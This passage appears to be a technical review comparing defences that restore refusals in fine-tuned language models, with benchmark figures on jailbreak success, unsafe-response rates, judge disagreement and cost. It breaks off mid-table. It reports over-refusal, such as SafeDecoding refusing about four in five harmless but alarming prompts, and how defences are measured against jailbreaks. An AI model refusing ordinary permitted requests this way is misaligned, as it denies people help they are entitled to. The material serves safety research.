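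The experts are very cautious. Vicuna, an early open chat model, scored 6.70 out of 10 on MT-Bench, while its expert scored 3.46 because it tended to refuse harmless prompts. With SafeDecoding, Vicuna scored 6.63, so limiting the expert's influence to two tokens and a shared list preserved nearly all of the model's usefulness.

SafeDecoding also made Vicuna much safer. Six kinds of jailbreak succeeded on 40% to 100% of attempts without a defence, and on 0% to 9% with SafeDecoding. The method helped less with Dolphin, a version of Llama 2 that its maker released as "uncensored". Dolphin's unsafe rate on AdvBench's plain harmful prompts fell only from 90% to 66%. Dolphin is the closest model in the paper to a badly damaged downstream model. Xu and colleagues had to change its system prompt before it produced any refusals they could use to train the expert.

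These rates come from a search for stock refusal phrases, which counts any response containing one as safe. This measure favors a method that controls only the opening of a reply. Xu and colleagues report that in 31 of 250 responses the model first refused and then complied. For Guanaco, another chat model, one jailbreak's success rate was 2% by the phrase search, but GPT-4 gave the same responses an average harm score of 2.54 on a scale from 1 (no harm) to 5 (extreme harm).

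### How Self-Reminder wraps a request

*Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2023) adds fixed text before and after the user's request. The text before the request tells the model to be "a responsible ChatGPT", to avoid harmful or misleading content, and to answer responsibly. The text after it repeats the reminder. Anyone who controls the prompt can add this text.

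They combined 58 jailbreak prompts with 10 harmful requests and ran the resulting 580 prompts five times on each model:

| Model | Jailbreak success, no defence | With Self-Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.2% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.7% |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 14.2% | 5.0% |
| Vicuna (13B) | 86.7% | 69.6% |

ChatGPT's starting rate is high partly because Xie and colleagues kept only jailbreaks that worked on it more than 20% of the time. Vicuna's row matters most for downstream models because its developers had not emphasised safety in training. Xie and colleagues suggest that a reminder helps only a model that has already learned to behave safely. The wrapper might therefore restore refusals that fine-tuning has only made less likely, but a model that has largely lost them may respond more like Vicuna.

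Xie and colleagues tested the reminder for side effects on 12 standard language tasks, including summarising and translation. Most scores barely changed. The largest drop, from 72.9 to 69.0, was on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They suggest that the reminder made ChatGPT choose the cautious answer "neutral" more often. None of the tasks was designed to test whether the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

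### Over-refusal that task scores miss

Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *SAFEINFER*, ran that test on SafeDecoding, using Llama-2-7b-chat and the harmless prompts of XSTest.

| Llama-2-7b-chat | No defence | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate, AdvBench | 20.0% | 4.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 46.9% | 45.7% |
| Maths (GSM8K) | 22.3% | 22.0% |
| Over-refusal (XSTest) | 17.8% | 80.3% |

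SafeDecoding eliminates three-quarters of the unsafe responses and lowers the general-knowledge score by only about one point. But the defended model also refuses four out of five harmless questions that sound alarming (last row).

The figure calls for some caution, partly because Banerjee and colleagues were proposing a rival method, SafeInfer, which scored 20.1% on the same test. Their description of the count is also garbled. It says that they counted fully compliant responses as the refusal rate, which would literally mean that an undefended Mistral model, which scored 5.2%, complied with only one harmless prompt in twenty. That is implausible, and their discussion treats a higher number as more over-refusal. Their setup also differed from Xu and colleagues', since the same undefended Llama 2 had an unsafe rate of 0% on AdvBench in the SafeDecoding paper. A different judge or system prompt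 could explain the gap.

Later tests suggest that over-refusal with SafeDecoding is below 80% on some models. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) reports that, with SafeDecoding, Vicuna handled 25.0% of XSTest prompts wrongly, Llama 3 14.9% and Qwen3 22.0%. These error rates include both refusals of harmless prompts and answers to harmful ones. If the test used all 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts in XSTest, over-refusal was at most 45% for Vicuna, 27% for Llama 3 and 40% for Qwen3. Those upper limits assume that every error was a refusal of a harmless prompt.

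*SecDecoding*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues, gets its safety signal from a pair of small models instead of a copy of the large one. Like SafeDecoding, it refuses too many harmless prompts. In tests by *SafeSpec* (2026), SecDecoding over-refused on 42% of XSTest prompts, compared with 10% for SafeSpec's own method.

Self-Reminder shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested it on diffusion language models, which fill in a passage over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. The average refusal rate on ordinary science, maths and coding questions stayed below 1%, but the rate on XSTest rose from 12.2% to about 20.6%.

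Refusals clearly lower a utility score only when they are indiscriminate. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, for example, having Llama 2 check its own output for harm cut its MT-Bench score from 6.38 to 1.31.

Unsafe rate and utility alone are therefore not enough to determine which of two defences is better. If SafeDecoding has a lower unsafe rate than a parameter edit, that may be because it refuses anything that sounds risky, including harmless requests. If the parameter edit has the lower rate, either method may still refuse many harmless requests. Leaving these refusals unmeasured favours whichever method refuses more, which isn't necessarily the paper's own.

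### How HyperSafe sends prompts to a refusal

Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026), in *HyperSafe*, leave both the fine-tuned model's weights and its choice of tokens untouched. They attach a small classifier, called a side network, that decides whether the model gets to answer at all:

1. The fine-tuned model reads the prompt. The side network has 12 layers, each a quarter as wide as the main model's, and each takes in activations from one of the main model's layers.
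2. Each side layer mixes those activations with the output of the side layer before it. Its input is μ × (main model's activations, shrunk to fit) + (1 − μ) × (previous side layer's output), where μ is a number between 0 and 1.
3. The last side layer feeds a score λ, from 0 for safe to 1 for harmful.
4. If λ is above 0.5, the user gets a refusal. If it is lower, the fine-tuned model answers as though the side network were not there.

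A third network, the hypernetwork, predicts the side network's weights, because training a new side network for every downstream model would take time and safety data. For each new downstream model, the user runs 50 prompts from the model's task through the model and averages the activations at each layer. The hypernetwork turns those averages, which Aliev and colleagues call a fingerprint, into a full set of side-network weights in one pass. The procedure takes less than a minute on one GPU.

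To train the hypernetwork, Aliev and colleagues first fine-tuned a base model on each of 22 datasets. They then trained a side network for each fine-tuned model, using about 7,000 harmful prompts plus harmless prompts from that model's dataset. The hypernetwork learned to produce similar side networks from the fingerprints. In each of three rounds, they held out four datasets and trained on the other 18, giving 12 held-out datasets in total. Each hypernetwork works for only one base model, so Llama and Qwen need separate ones.

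The table shows averages over the 12 held-out datasets. HEx-PHI is Qi and colleagues' set of 330 harmful prompts, and OneShot repairs the finished model by fine-tuning it on a single safety example.

| Model and measure (%) | Aligned original | Fine-tuned | OneShot | HyperSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, harmful, BeaverTails | 4.0 | 22.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmful, AdvBench | 0.2 | 23.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
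| Llama 3 8B, harmful, HEx-PHI | 4.0 | 22.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, task accuracy | 47.7 | 69.3 | 54.0 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2 7B, harmful, BeaverTails | 3.6 | 19.2 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2 7B, harmful, AdvBench | 0.6 | 18.6 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2 7B, harmful, HEx-PHI | 4.7 | 30.8 | 6.6 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2 7B, task accuracy | 53.4 | 73.0 | 66.6 | 72.8 |

The method cuts average harmful rates from between 19% and 31% to below 1%, and average accuracy stays within one percentage point of the fine-tuned model's. The harmful training prompts came from a separate part of BeaverTails, which is also one of the test sets, so AdvBench and HEx-PHI are cleaner tests. Side networks generated for four LoRA models also worked on fully fine-tuned versions of the same models, cutting the average harmful rate from 14.6% to 0.1%.

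The harmful rate after HyperSafe is more certain than the size of the reduction. For the Llama model fine-tuned on ARC, a set of science questions, the paper reports a harmful rate before repair of 41.7% in its main results and 8.6% in its comparison with full fine-tuning. The rate with HyperSafe is zero in both.

### Whether HyperSafe over-refuses

The models repaired with HyperSafe gave harmful responses to 0.1% of BeaverTails prompts, compared with 4.0% for the original aligned Llama, so they are stricter than the model whose safety they were meant to recover. This is a reason to test for over-refusal, but Aliev and colleagues did not use XSTest or any other over-refusal test.

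The accuracy figures give some indirect evidence of how often HyperSafe refuses harmless prompts. Any harmless prompt that scores below the threshold gets the fine-tuned model's own answer, so HyperSafe can lower accuracy only by refusing harmless prompts. Most Llama models lost 0.4 points or less, about as much as random variation could produce (one model gained 0.3). But the model that sorts news articles by topic fell from 94.1% to 90.6%, and the one fine-tuned on Dolly's general instructions fell from 37.8% to 34.4%. If these models would have answered the refused prompts correctly at their usual rates, HyperSafe refused about 4% of the news articles and 9% of the Dolly instructions. The Qwen models fine-tuned on the same two datasets lost almost nothing.

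Those prompts also came from the task each side network was built for. The harmless examples in its training data and the 50 prompts used for its fingerprint came from the same kind of task. Accuracy on that task therefore can't show whether HyperSafe refuses harmless requests from other fields.

Such a classifier can easily become too strict. When Aliev and colleagues removed the part of the training objective that checks harmless prompts, average accuracy on four tasks fell from 61.6% to 48.9%, while the harmful rate stayed at zero. The full version avoids this problem on its own tasks, and an over-refusal test would show whether it also does so on other tasks.

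### The comparison with Llama Guard 4

Llama Guard 4 is Meta's general-purpose safety classifier, a separate model with 12 billion parameters. Aliev and colleagues argue that a classifier built for one fine-tuned model should catch failures that a general one misses, and they report these rates:

| Test set | Llama Guard 4 | HyperSafe |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 6.7% | 0.0% |
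| BeaverTails | 53.6% | 0.1% |

The columns appear to measure different things. HyperSafe's figures are the share of prompts that drew a harmful response from the whole system, while Llama Guard 4's are the share of harmful prompts that the classifier failed to flag. On BeaverTails, the worst of the Llama models gave harmful responses to 41.7% of prompts with no defence, and adding a filter can't raise that rate to the 53.6% listed for Llama Guard 4.

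A prompt that gets past the filter does harm only if the model complies. The average fine-tuned Llama model complied with 22.4% of BeaverTails prompts. If the filter's misses were unrelated to the model's compliance, the combination would give harmful responses to about 12% of prompts (0.536 × 0.224). The same calculation gives about 1.5% for both AdvBench and HEx-PHI. HyperSafe would still be ahead, but by much less than in the table. The paper also doesn't report how many harmless prompts Llama Guard 4 blocks, so its higher miss rate may partly reflect a more lenient threshold.

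### Separating a defence's effect from the model's own refusals

The same problem affects any defence placed around a model that already refuses many harmful requests. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, studied it for guards, which read a prompt and either block it or pass it on. A blocked prompt gets a fixed refusal message and never reaches the model, so each refusal has exactly one source. Whoever runs the test can count the fixed messages, count the model's own refusals among the remaining responses, and calculate

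guard's share = guard blocks ÷ (guard blocks + model refusals)

The researchers tested one guard on two open models, using 100 disguised harmful requests in each test. The guard blocked 28 to 30 requests and the models refused another 34 to 44, so the guard accounted for 41% to 45% of the requests stopped. When the guard was shown the plain request behind the disguise, which no deployed guard would see, it blocked 98 and its share rose to 99%. A results table that reported only the combined safety rate would not separate the guard's contribution from the model's in either setup.

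The share still overstates the guard's effect, because the model might have refused some of the blocked prompts anyway. Measuring that effect requires also running the model without the defence. In one of these tests, the guard blocked 28 prompts, but harmful responses fell by only 9, from 57 to 48.

HyperSafe also issues its refusals separately, so Aliev and colleagues could have published both counts. Their undefended rates at least show the net effect. On BeaverTails, HyperSafe prevented about 22 harmful responses per 100 prompts for the average Llama model, and the other 78 or so prompts would not have drawn a harmful response anyway. The news-sorting Llama model had an undefended rate of only 0.8% on AdvBench, so its perfect score with HyperSafe is almost no evidence of HyperSafe's effect.

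SafeDecoding and Self-Reminder leave no such record, since the model writes the refusal in its own words. Measuring their effect requires running every prompt with and without the defence, using the same model and judge. If 70 out of 100 harmful prompts are safe both times, 26 become safe, 1 becomes unsafe and 3 stay unsafe, the defended model is safe on 96 prompts, but the defence accounts for a net gain of only 25. Harmless prompts need the same comparison. In Banerjee and colleagues' test, SafeDecoding raised Llama 2's over-refusal rate by about 62 percentage points, from 18%.

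A defence cannot measurably improve safety on a test set where the model is already safe. In Xu and colleagues' tests on two sets of plain harmful prompts, AdvBench and HEx-PHI, Llama 2 had unsafe rates of 0% and 2% without a defence and 0% and 1% with SafeDecoding. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) found that most of the defences it tested did well on both sets.

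Phrase matching can also mistake answers for refusals when a defence works through the prompt. *When the Defense Writes the Refusal* (Nutfullin, Evgrafov and Namiot, 2026) examined 28,000 responses to harmless questions from models that take both images and text, most of them with a safety prompt or other defence added. A keyword search flagged 7,532 responses as refusals, while a judge model's labels implied about 138. Most of the false alarms came from a prompt that told the model to consider whether the request was harmful, illegal or unethical, because the model repeated those words before answering the question.

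Self-Reminder could produce similar errors. Xie and colleagues noticed that it made ChatGPT talk more about its responsibilities as an AI, and Xu and colleagues scored it with a phrase list that includes "As an AI".

### What each method costs to run

A parameter edit costs nothing per request once someone has applied it. Inference-time methods add work to every request, though usually not much.

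| Method | Preparation | Extra work per request | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Reminder | None | 39 more words of prompt | 1.01× |
| SafeDecoding | Under a minute of LoRA training | A second model reads the prompt and scores two tokens | 1.03× to 1.07× |
| HyperSafe | 50 prompts and under a minute, given a trained hypernetwork | A side network with 3–4% as many parameters reads the activations | Not reported |
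| Llama Guard 4 | None | A separate 12-billion-parameter model reads the prompt | Not reported |

Xu and colleagues measured the timings for Self-Reminder and SafeDecoding on Llama 2 and Vicuna, averaging the time per token over replies to a mix of jailbreak prompts and ordinary requests. The timings would differ for some downstream models. SafeDecoding's expert has to read the whole prompt, but it seems to add little time because the original model then writes most of the reply alone. With a model that reads a long medical record and returns a one-word code, SafeDecoding would do nearly all of the work twice. Self-Reminder's timing doesn't reflect any extra text that the reminder causes the model to write, because it is an average per token.

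*Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) combines safety-aware decoding with speculative sampling, a standard technique in which a small model drafts tokens and a larger one checks them. The method switches between a rule that favours safety and one that favours usefulness, depending on how often the two models agree. The paper reports faster generation overall.

Most of the work in HyperSafe happens before inference. Each base model requires fine-tuning about 18 versions, training a side network for each version, and then training a hypernetwork of about 230 million parameters. That is a lot of work to repair one downstream model, but it could be worthwhile for a company that hosts hundreds of them on the same base. At inference time, the side network only has to check each prompt once. Llama Guard 4 needs no such preparation, but it is larger than the 7- and 8-billion-parameter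 models it would protect here, and it takes up additional memory for as long as the service runs.

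## How EnchTable and SafeGene transfer safety

EnchTable and SafeGene both change a fine-tuned model's weights. They derive the change by comparing an aligned model with a copy that has lost some of its safety training. EnchTable subtracts the copy's weights from the aligned model's, as RESTA does, and then works out how much of the difference to add to each layer. SafeGene trains a small adapter that makes the weakened copy behave safely again, then attaches the same adapter to other models.

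### How EnchTable extracts a safety vector

Wu and colleagues use the same kind of safety vector as RESTA, Δ = θ_aligned − θ_unsafe, where θ_unsafe stands for the aligned model's weights after harmful fine-tuning. EnchTable differs in how it runs that fine-tuning. In place of the model's real output, it uses a linear approximation:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ_aligned) + (θ − θ_aligned)ᵀ ∇f(x; θ_aligned)

Here x is a prompt, f(x; θ) is the model's output with weights θ, and ∇f(x; θ_aligned) is a list of slopes that give the rate at which the output changes with each weight. Ordinary training recomputes these slopes as the weights change, but EnchTable always uses the slopes at θ_aligned.

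Linearizing a model is useful because changes to a linear model don't interact. For example, if a model has one weight, θ, that starts at 1, and its output is θ², raising the weight by 0.5 raises the output by 1.25, but doing so twice raises it by 3, more than 2 × 1.25. The linear version uses the slope at θ = 1, which is 2, so each change adds 1 and the two together add 2. If safety and coding were two such changes in the linear version, adding one would not change the other's effect.

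Wu and colleagues take the idea from *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023), which found that linearised models keep the effects of different weight changes better separated than ordinary models do. They expect a vector trained this way to interfere less with other skills. The mathematics doesn't guarantee this, because the approximation is accurate only close to θ_aligned, and EnchTable adds the vector to an ordinary, non-linear model whose weights have moved away from that point during fine-tuning.

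### How EnchTable sizes the vector for each layer

Applying the vector to a downstream model takes five steps:

1. Subtract the pre-trained model from the downstream model to get the task update, Δ_task = θ_fine-tuned − θ_pre-trained.
2. Compute one scaling factor for the whole model, α = β × ‖Δ_task‖ / ‖Δ‖. The length ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and β is a setting with a default of 0.1. With that default, αΔ is a tenth as long as the task update.
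3. In each layer i, use singular value decomposition to break both changes into simple parts. Each part has a size, an input direction (the pattern it responds to) and an output direction (the pattern it produces). Keep the larger half of the parts from each change.
4. Measure how much the two sets of parts overlap: s_i = ‖(UᵀU − I) Σ (VᵀV − I)‖₁.
5. Add the scaled vector: θ_i,repaired = θ_i,fine-tuned + α × exp(−s_i) × Δ_i.

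In step 4, the columns of U and V are the output and input directions of all the parts kept from both changes, and the diagonal of Σ holds their sizes. Each entry of UᵀU measures how closely two output directions line up, from −1 to 1. Subtracting the identity matrix I removes each direction's match with itself. The norm ‖·‖₁ is the largest column sum of absolute values.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the task update has a length of 60 across the model and the safety vector a length of 2, so α = 0.1 × 60/2 = 3. In one layer, we keep one part of each change, with size 0.2 for safety and 2 for the task. The two parts have a similarity of 0.5 in their output directions and 0.6 in their input directions.

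| Quantity | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| UᵀU − I | 0, 0.5 | 0.5, 0 |
| Σ | 0.2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| VᵀV − I | 0, 0.6 | 0.6, 0 |
| Product of all three | 0.6, 0 | 0, 0.06 |

The larger column total is 0.6, so s = 0.6 and exp(−0.6) is about 0.55. EnchTable therefore multiplies the layer's safety vector by 3 × 0.55, or about 1.65. A weight of 0.250 after fine-tuning, with a safety-vector entry of 0.010, becomes 0.2665. In a layer with no overlap, s would be 0 and the same weight would become 0.280. Overlap counts only when both the input and output directions overlap, so if the input directions were at right angles, s would be 0 however well the output directions matched.

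The size of the task update affects both factors in opposite ways. If fine-tuning had moved every weight in the example twice as far, α would be 6 and s would be 1.2, so the multiplier would be 1.81, barely higher than before. At four times the distance, the multiplier would be 1.09. So where safety and task overlap, a model that fine-tuning has changed a lot doesn't necessarily get a stronger repair.

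Decomposing the matrices takes time. *TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports 430 seconds of computation per downstream model, compared with about 7 for RESTA's plain addition. That paper proposes a rival method and shares two authors with EnchTable.

### Which parts of EnchTable matter

Wu and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and tested each version on a Llama 3 coding model, editing only its attention layers. Unsafe rates are plain averages over their four test sets, and coding scores are averages over two sets of programming problems.

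| Version | Unsafe rate | Coding score |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.802 | 0.674 |
| Linear training, no scaling | 0.806 | 0.674 |
| Scaling, ordinary training | 0.637 | 0.577 |
| Linear training and scaling | 0.029 | 0.632 |
| Linear training and scaling, unaligned source model | 0.727 | 0.653 |

Without scaling, the safety vector left the unrepaired model's coding score unchanged and its unsafe rate nearly unchanged, which suggests that the raw vector was too small to matter. The layer factor exp(−s) can only shrink the vector, so α must have enlarged it. With β at 0.1, that means the task update was more than ten times as long as the safety vector. On this model, scaling seems to have helped mainly by enlarging a small vector, whereas Wu and colleagues present it as a way to keep a large one from interfering with the task.

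This ablation also removes α and the layer factors together, so it can't show whether measuring the overlap helps enough to justify the extra work. Testing a version with α alone, or one that multiplies the whole vector by a single well-chosen number as RESTA does, would show that.

Linear training may not be essential, even though the model in the table was both less safe and worse at coding without it. RESTA gets its vector from ordinary training and reached an unsafe rate of 0.020 on the same coding model in the same paper, so ordinary training can produce a vector that restores refusals. Perhaps such a vector needs a different β than one from linear training, and a sweep over β for both kinds would settle this.

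The last row is easier to explain because an unaligned model has few refusals to lose. Harmful training therefore changes little that is specific to safety, and the difference in weights contains little worth transferring. This supports the premise of safety transfer that the benefit comes from the aligned model's own training.

β works only within a narrow range. Wu and colleagues use the unsafe rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 0.030, as their bound for a safe model. The repaired coding model stayed below it only for β between about 0.1 and 0.14. The default of 0.1 is at the edge of that range, so its unsafe rate of 0.029 only just passes. The unsafe rate was lowest near 0.12 and rose again above that, while the coding score declined as β increased. The amount of harmful training also needs to be balanced, because too little produces a weak vector and too much makes the model overfit to the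 harmful examples.

All of these tests used the coding model, so they don't show where the range lies for other models. Someone repairing a new model would need to try several values of β and test each on harmful prompts. The committee that accepted the paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy listed the effort of such tuning among its concerns.

### How SafeGene learns a reusable adapter

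Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, aim at the case where a company keeps fine-tuning new versions of a model and doesn't want to repeat the safety training each time. They prepare one adapter for each base model, in three steps, and adjust its strength in a fourth:

1. Copy the aligned model and weaken the copy's safety slightly by fine-tuning it on harmful examples.
2. Freeze the weakened copy, add LoRA matrices B and A to every layer, and train those matrices to bring the safe behaviour back.
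3. Keep the 70% of layers that respond most strongly to harmful prompts compared with harmless ones, and discard the rest of the adapter.
4. Attach the adapter to a downstream model, and train one number per remaining layer that sets how strongly the adapter acts there.

The training in step 2 minimises

L = L_safe + L_match + 0.5 × L_harmless

L_safe is small when the copy gives safe answers to harmful prompts. L_match is small when the copy's token probabilities on those prompts are close to the aligned model's, and L_harmless is small when the copy still answers harmless prompts well.

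For step 3, Wang and colleagues run harmful and harmless prompts through the copy with its adapter attached and record the average size of each layer's activations. A layer's score is its average on harmful prompts minus a constant times its average on harmless ones, or zero if the result is negative.

In step 4, a layer's weights become W + a × BA, where W is the fine-tuned weight matrix and a is a learned number. Each a starts at 1. Training uses 64 harmful prompts and 64 examples from the downstream task, plus two penalties for each layer, 0.1 × (a − 1)² and 0.01 × |a|. The first keeps a near 1 and the second pulls it slightly towards 0. With the penalties alone, a would settle at 0.95.

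Step 4 trains only about 20 of these numbers for a model with 28 layers, but it still needs some of the downstream task's data. EnchTable needs no training or task data once its safety vector exists. SafeGene could do nearly as well without step 4, though. On Qwen2.5-7B, fixing every a at 1 gave an average unsafe rate of 35.9% on BeaverTails, compared with 34.6% after step 4 and 49.6% with no adapter, so about nine-tenths of the improvement came from the fixed adapter. Step 4 also raised task accuracy by about half a point.

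### SafeGene on five model families

Wang and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune five instruction-tuned models separately on each of four tasks, with 9,000 examples per task, which gave 20 downstream models. The tasks were: sorting news by topic (AG News), judging sentiment (SST2), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ). They tested safety on three sets of harmful prompts, BeaverTails, AdvBench and DirectRefusal, and labelled the responses with Beaver-dam-7B, a judge model trained on BeaverTails data. The table shows the unsafe rate averaged over the three sets and four tasks.

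| Model | Unsafe rate, original | Fine-tuned | With SafeGene | Accuracy, fine-tuned → SafeGene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 42.9% | 32.5% | 90.8% → 91.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 51.0% | 29.4% | 87.4% → 87.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6% | 41.9% | 32.6% | 87.8% → 87.5% |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.1% | 23.7% | 11.8% | 93.4% → 94.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 40.2% | 35.8% | 91.0% → 90.3% |
| Average | 32.21% | 39.91% | 28.44% | 90.06% → 90.12% |

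The unsafe rate fell for every one of the 20 models, by amounts ranging from 21.5 percentage points for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 4.4 for Llama. Average accuracy barely changed, but it was raised by a large gain for GLM on news sorting, from 89.8% to 95.7% with the adapter. Across the other 19 models, accuracy fell by about a quarter of a point.

Fine-tuning raised GLM's unsafe rate by only half a point, and the adapter then cut the rate to about half that of the original model. SafeGene must be adding caution here, since there was almost no damage to undo. Wang and colleagues didn't test for over-refusal, though they recommend checking for it before deployment.

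Two of the three sets of harmful test prompts also resemble the data used to make the adapter, and the judge was trained on data from the same source, BeaverTails. The examples used to weaken the copy came from BeaverTails' training set, and DirectRefusal began as a training set that Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built in *Safety Tax* from refusals to BeaverTails questions. Wang and colleagues did keep their training and test examples separate.

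On AdvBench, the more independent test, the unsafe rate fell by an average of 10 points across all the models, compared with 12 on each of the other two sets, so most of the gain carries over. For Qwen2.5-7B, however, it fell by only 4 points on AdvBench, from 33.7% to 29.8%, compared with 15 on BeaverTails. The original model's rate on AdvBench was 24.2%, so the adapter reversed less than half of the increase.

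### SafeGene against other safe-adaptation methods

Wang and colleagues compared SafeGene with three other methods on the two Qwen2.5 models. Safe LoRA projects the fine-tuning update, and SafeMERGE merges a separately trained safety adapter into some of the fine-tuned layers. SaLoRA builds a fixed safety module into the fine-tuning, so applying it to an already fine-tuned model requires fine-tuning again. The unsafe rates from this comparison cover only BeaverTails and DirectRefusal.

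| Method | Unsafe rate, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Unsafe rate, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.4% | – | 35.4% |
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 54.8% | 87.4% | 47.5% |
| Safe LoRA | 52.2% | 87.9% | 40.6% |
| SafeMERGE | 42.0% | 87.2% | 37.8% |
| SaLoRA | 46.4% | 86.5% | 36.8% |
| SafeGene | 32.0% | 87.1% | 33.8% |

SafeMERGE ranks second on the smaller model. The paper reports 41.2% for SaLoRA, which would put SaLoRA second, but the paper's results for SaLoRA on the four tasks average 46.4%.

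SafeGene's 10-point lead on the smaller model is far too large to be sampling noise. Its 3-point lead on the larger model is about twice the standard error, if we count the four tasks as one sample because they share the same prompts. The missing AdvBench results matter most for the larger model, where SafeGene's gain on AdvBench was small.

Every method used the same fine-tuning data, and those that needed safety data used the same 3,000 examples. The other methods ran at their default settings, while SafeGene's 70% share of layers was the best of several values tried on Qwen2.5-7B and BeaverTails. This tuning gives SafeGene some advantage on the 7B model but is less likely to explain its larger lead on the 1.5B model. SafeMERGE returned the 1.5B model roughly to its original unsafe rate, which is the goal of a repair, while SafeGene went 11 points lower.

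### Why the two sets of results cannot be ranked

The EnchTable and SafeGene papers measured very different things, so their final unsafe rates on Llama 3 (2.9% for EnchTable on the coding model and 35.8% for SafeGene) don't show that EnchTable is far better.

| | EnchTable | SafeGene |
|---|---|---|
| Main downstream models | Public models for code, maths and medicine | Models the researchers fine-tuned for four classification tasks |
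| Harmful prompts | 4,710 from SALAD-Bench, CatQA, DangerousQA and HarmfulQA | 3,013 from BeaverTails, AdvBench and DirectRefusal |
| Judge model | MD-Judge-v0.2 | Beaver-dam-7B |
| Data needed for each downstream model | None | 64 harmful prompts and 64 task examples |
| Original Llama 3 8B, unsafe rate | 3.0% | 36.7% |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 80.2% (code), 47.1% (maths), 8.3% (medicine) | 40.2% (average of four tasks) |

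The problem is clearest in the row for the original model. A method that perfectly restored Llama's original behaviour would still have an unsafe rate of 36.7% under SafeGene's protocol. EnchTable's unsafe rate would probably also be much higher under that protocol.

Harder prompts can't explain all of this gap. Aliev and colleagues, who also tested an aligned Llama 3 8B, found harmful responses to 0.2% of AdvBench prompts, while Wang and colleagues report 33.5% on the same benchmark. Two likely causes are the judge and the way each team generated its responses. *WildGuard* (2024) tested many judge models on labelled responses, using the F1 score, which is high only if a judge catches most harmful responses and raises few false alarms. Beaver-dam scored 89.9 out of 100 on BeaverTails but 58.4 on HarmBench. An earlier version of MD-Judge had a smaller drop, from 86.7 to 81.6.

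The unsafe rates that Wang and colleagues report depend heavily on the judge. They had a second judge, Qwen3.5-Flash, label a sample of 2,400 responses from the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B models. It marked 80 as harmful, or about 3%, while Beaver-dam's rate on the full test sets was 43%. With SafeGene the count fell to 11. The adapter lowers the unsafe rate under both judges, which is good evidence of a real gain, but the rates without it differ enormously. Part of the reason may be that Qwen3.5-Flash was given only the response, and an answer that helps with a crime can look innocent without the question. Under this judge SafeGene's unsafe rate is 0.5%, lower than EnchTable's 2.9%, so a different judge would be enough to reverse the naive ranking.

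One could try to correct for the different starting points by asking what share of the damage each method repaired:

share repaired = (fine-tuned rate − repaired rate) ÷ (fine-tuned rate − original rate)

EnchTable's share on the coding model is 100%, and SafeGene's average across its five families is 149%. But the formula is unreliable when fine-tuning did little harm. For GLM it gives about 2,200%, because the denominator is only half a percentage point. A method also scores higher if it refuses more than the original model did, whether or not the extra refusals are wanted.

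EnchTable did much worse under another protocol than in its own paper, and mostly failed to restore safety. Li and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B on harmful examples, either alone or mixed with a useful task, and then applied EnchTable. In 11 of 12 settings, only 4% to 44% of the repaired models' responses to harmful prompts were safe. Task accuracy improved or stayed within a point of the unrepaired model's.

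One possible reason is that, at the default β, EnchTable's scaling rule makes the added vector a tenth as long as the fine-tuning update. That can be enough if safety damage is a small by-product of learning to code. But if the whole update consists of harmful training, even an exactly opposite vector would cancel only a tenth of it. Li and colleagues list EnchTable's strength as 1 but don't explain how that relates to β, so this explanation may not apply to their runs.

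SafeGene might have trouble with such models too, because it learns its adapter from a single weakened copy. When Li and colleagues trained their own patch on a single weakened model, 9.0% of responses were safe, compared with 9.6% without a repair. Training the patch on many successive stages of a harmful fine-tuning run raised the share to 100%. Wang and colleagues tested SafeGene only after harmless fine-tuning, which did much less damage.

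## EnchTable against eight baselines

Wu and colleagues got much better results with EnchTable than Li and colleagues did later. Wu's group compared it with six parameter edits and two inference-time methods, and found that only EnchTable made every model safer without a large loss of skill. They tested the widest range of baselines of any safety-transfer paper described so far, but many of those baselines barely worked.

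### The main comparison

Wu and colleagues downloaded three public downstream models with the Llama 3 architecture and 8 billion parameters: Code-Llama-3-8B for programming, MAmmoTH2-8B-Plus for maths and Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B for medicine. They gave each model 4,710 harmful prompts from four test sets and used the judge model MD-Judge-v0.2 to label the responses. They measured task performance with programming problems from HumanEval and HumanEval Plus, maths problems from GSM8K and MATH, and medical exam questions from MedQA. They again used Llama-3-8B-Instruct's unsafe rate of 0.030 as the reference for safety.

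The comparison includes three variants of EnchTable. One edits the attention layers, which relate the tokens of a text to each other, one edits the feed-forward (FFN) layers, which process each token separately, and one edits both. The FFN variant skips the first 12 and last 12 of the model's 32 layers to fit in one GPU's memory. Each cell below gives the average unsafe rate, then the average utility score.

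| Method | Code | Maths | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.802 / 0.674 | 0.471 / 0.597 | 0.083 / 0.737 |
| Safe LoRA | 0.048 / 0.537 | 0.576 / 0.030 | 0.048 / 0.569 |
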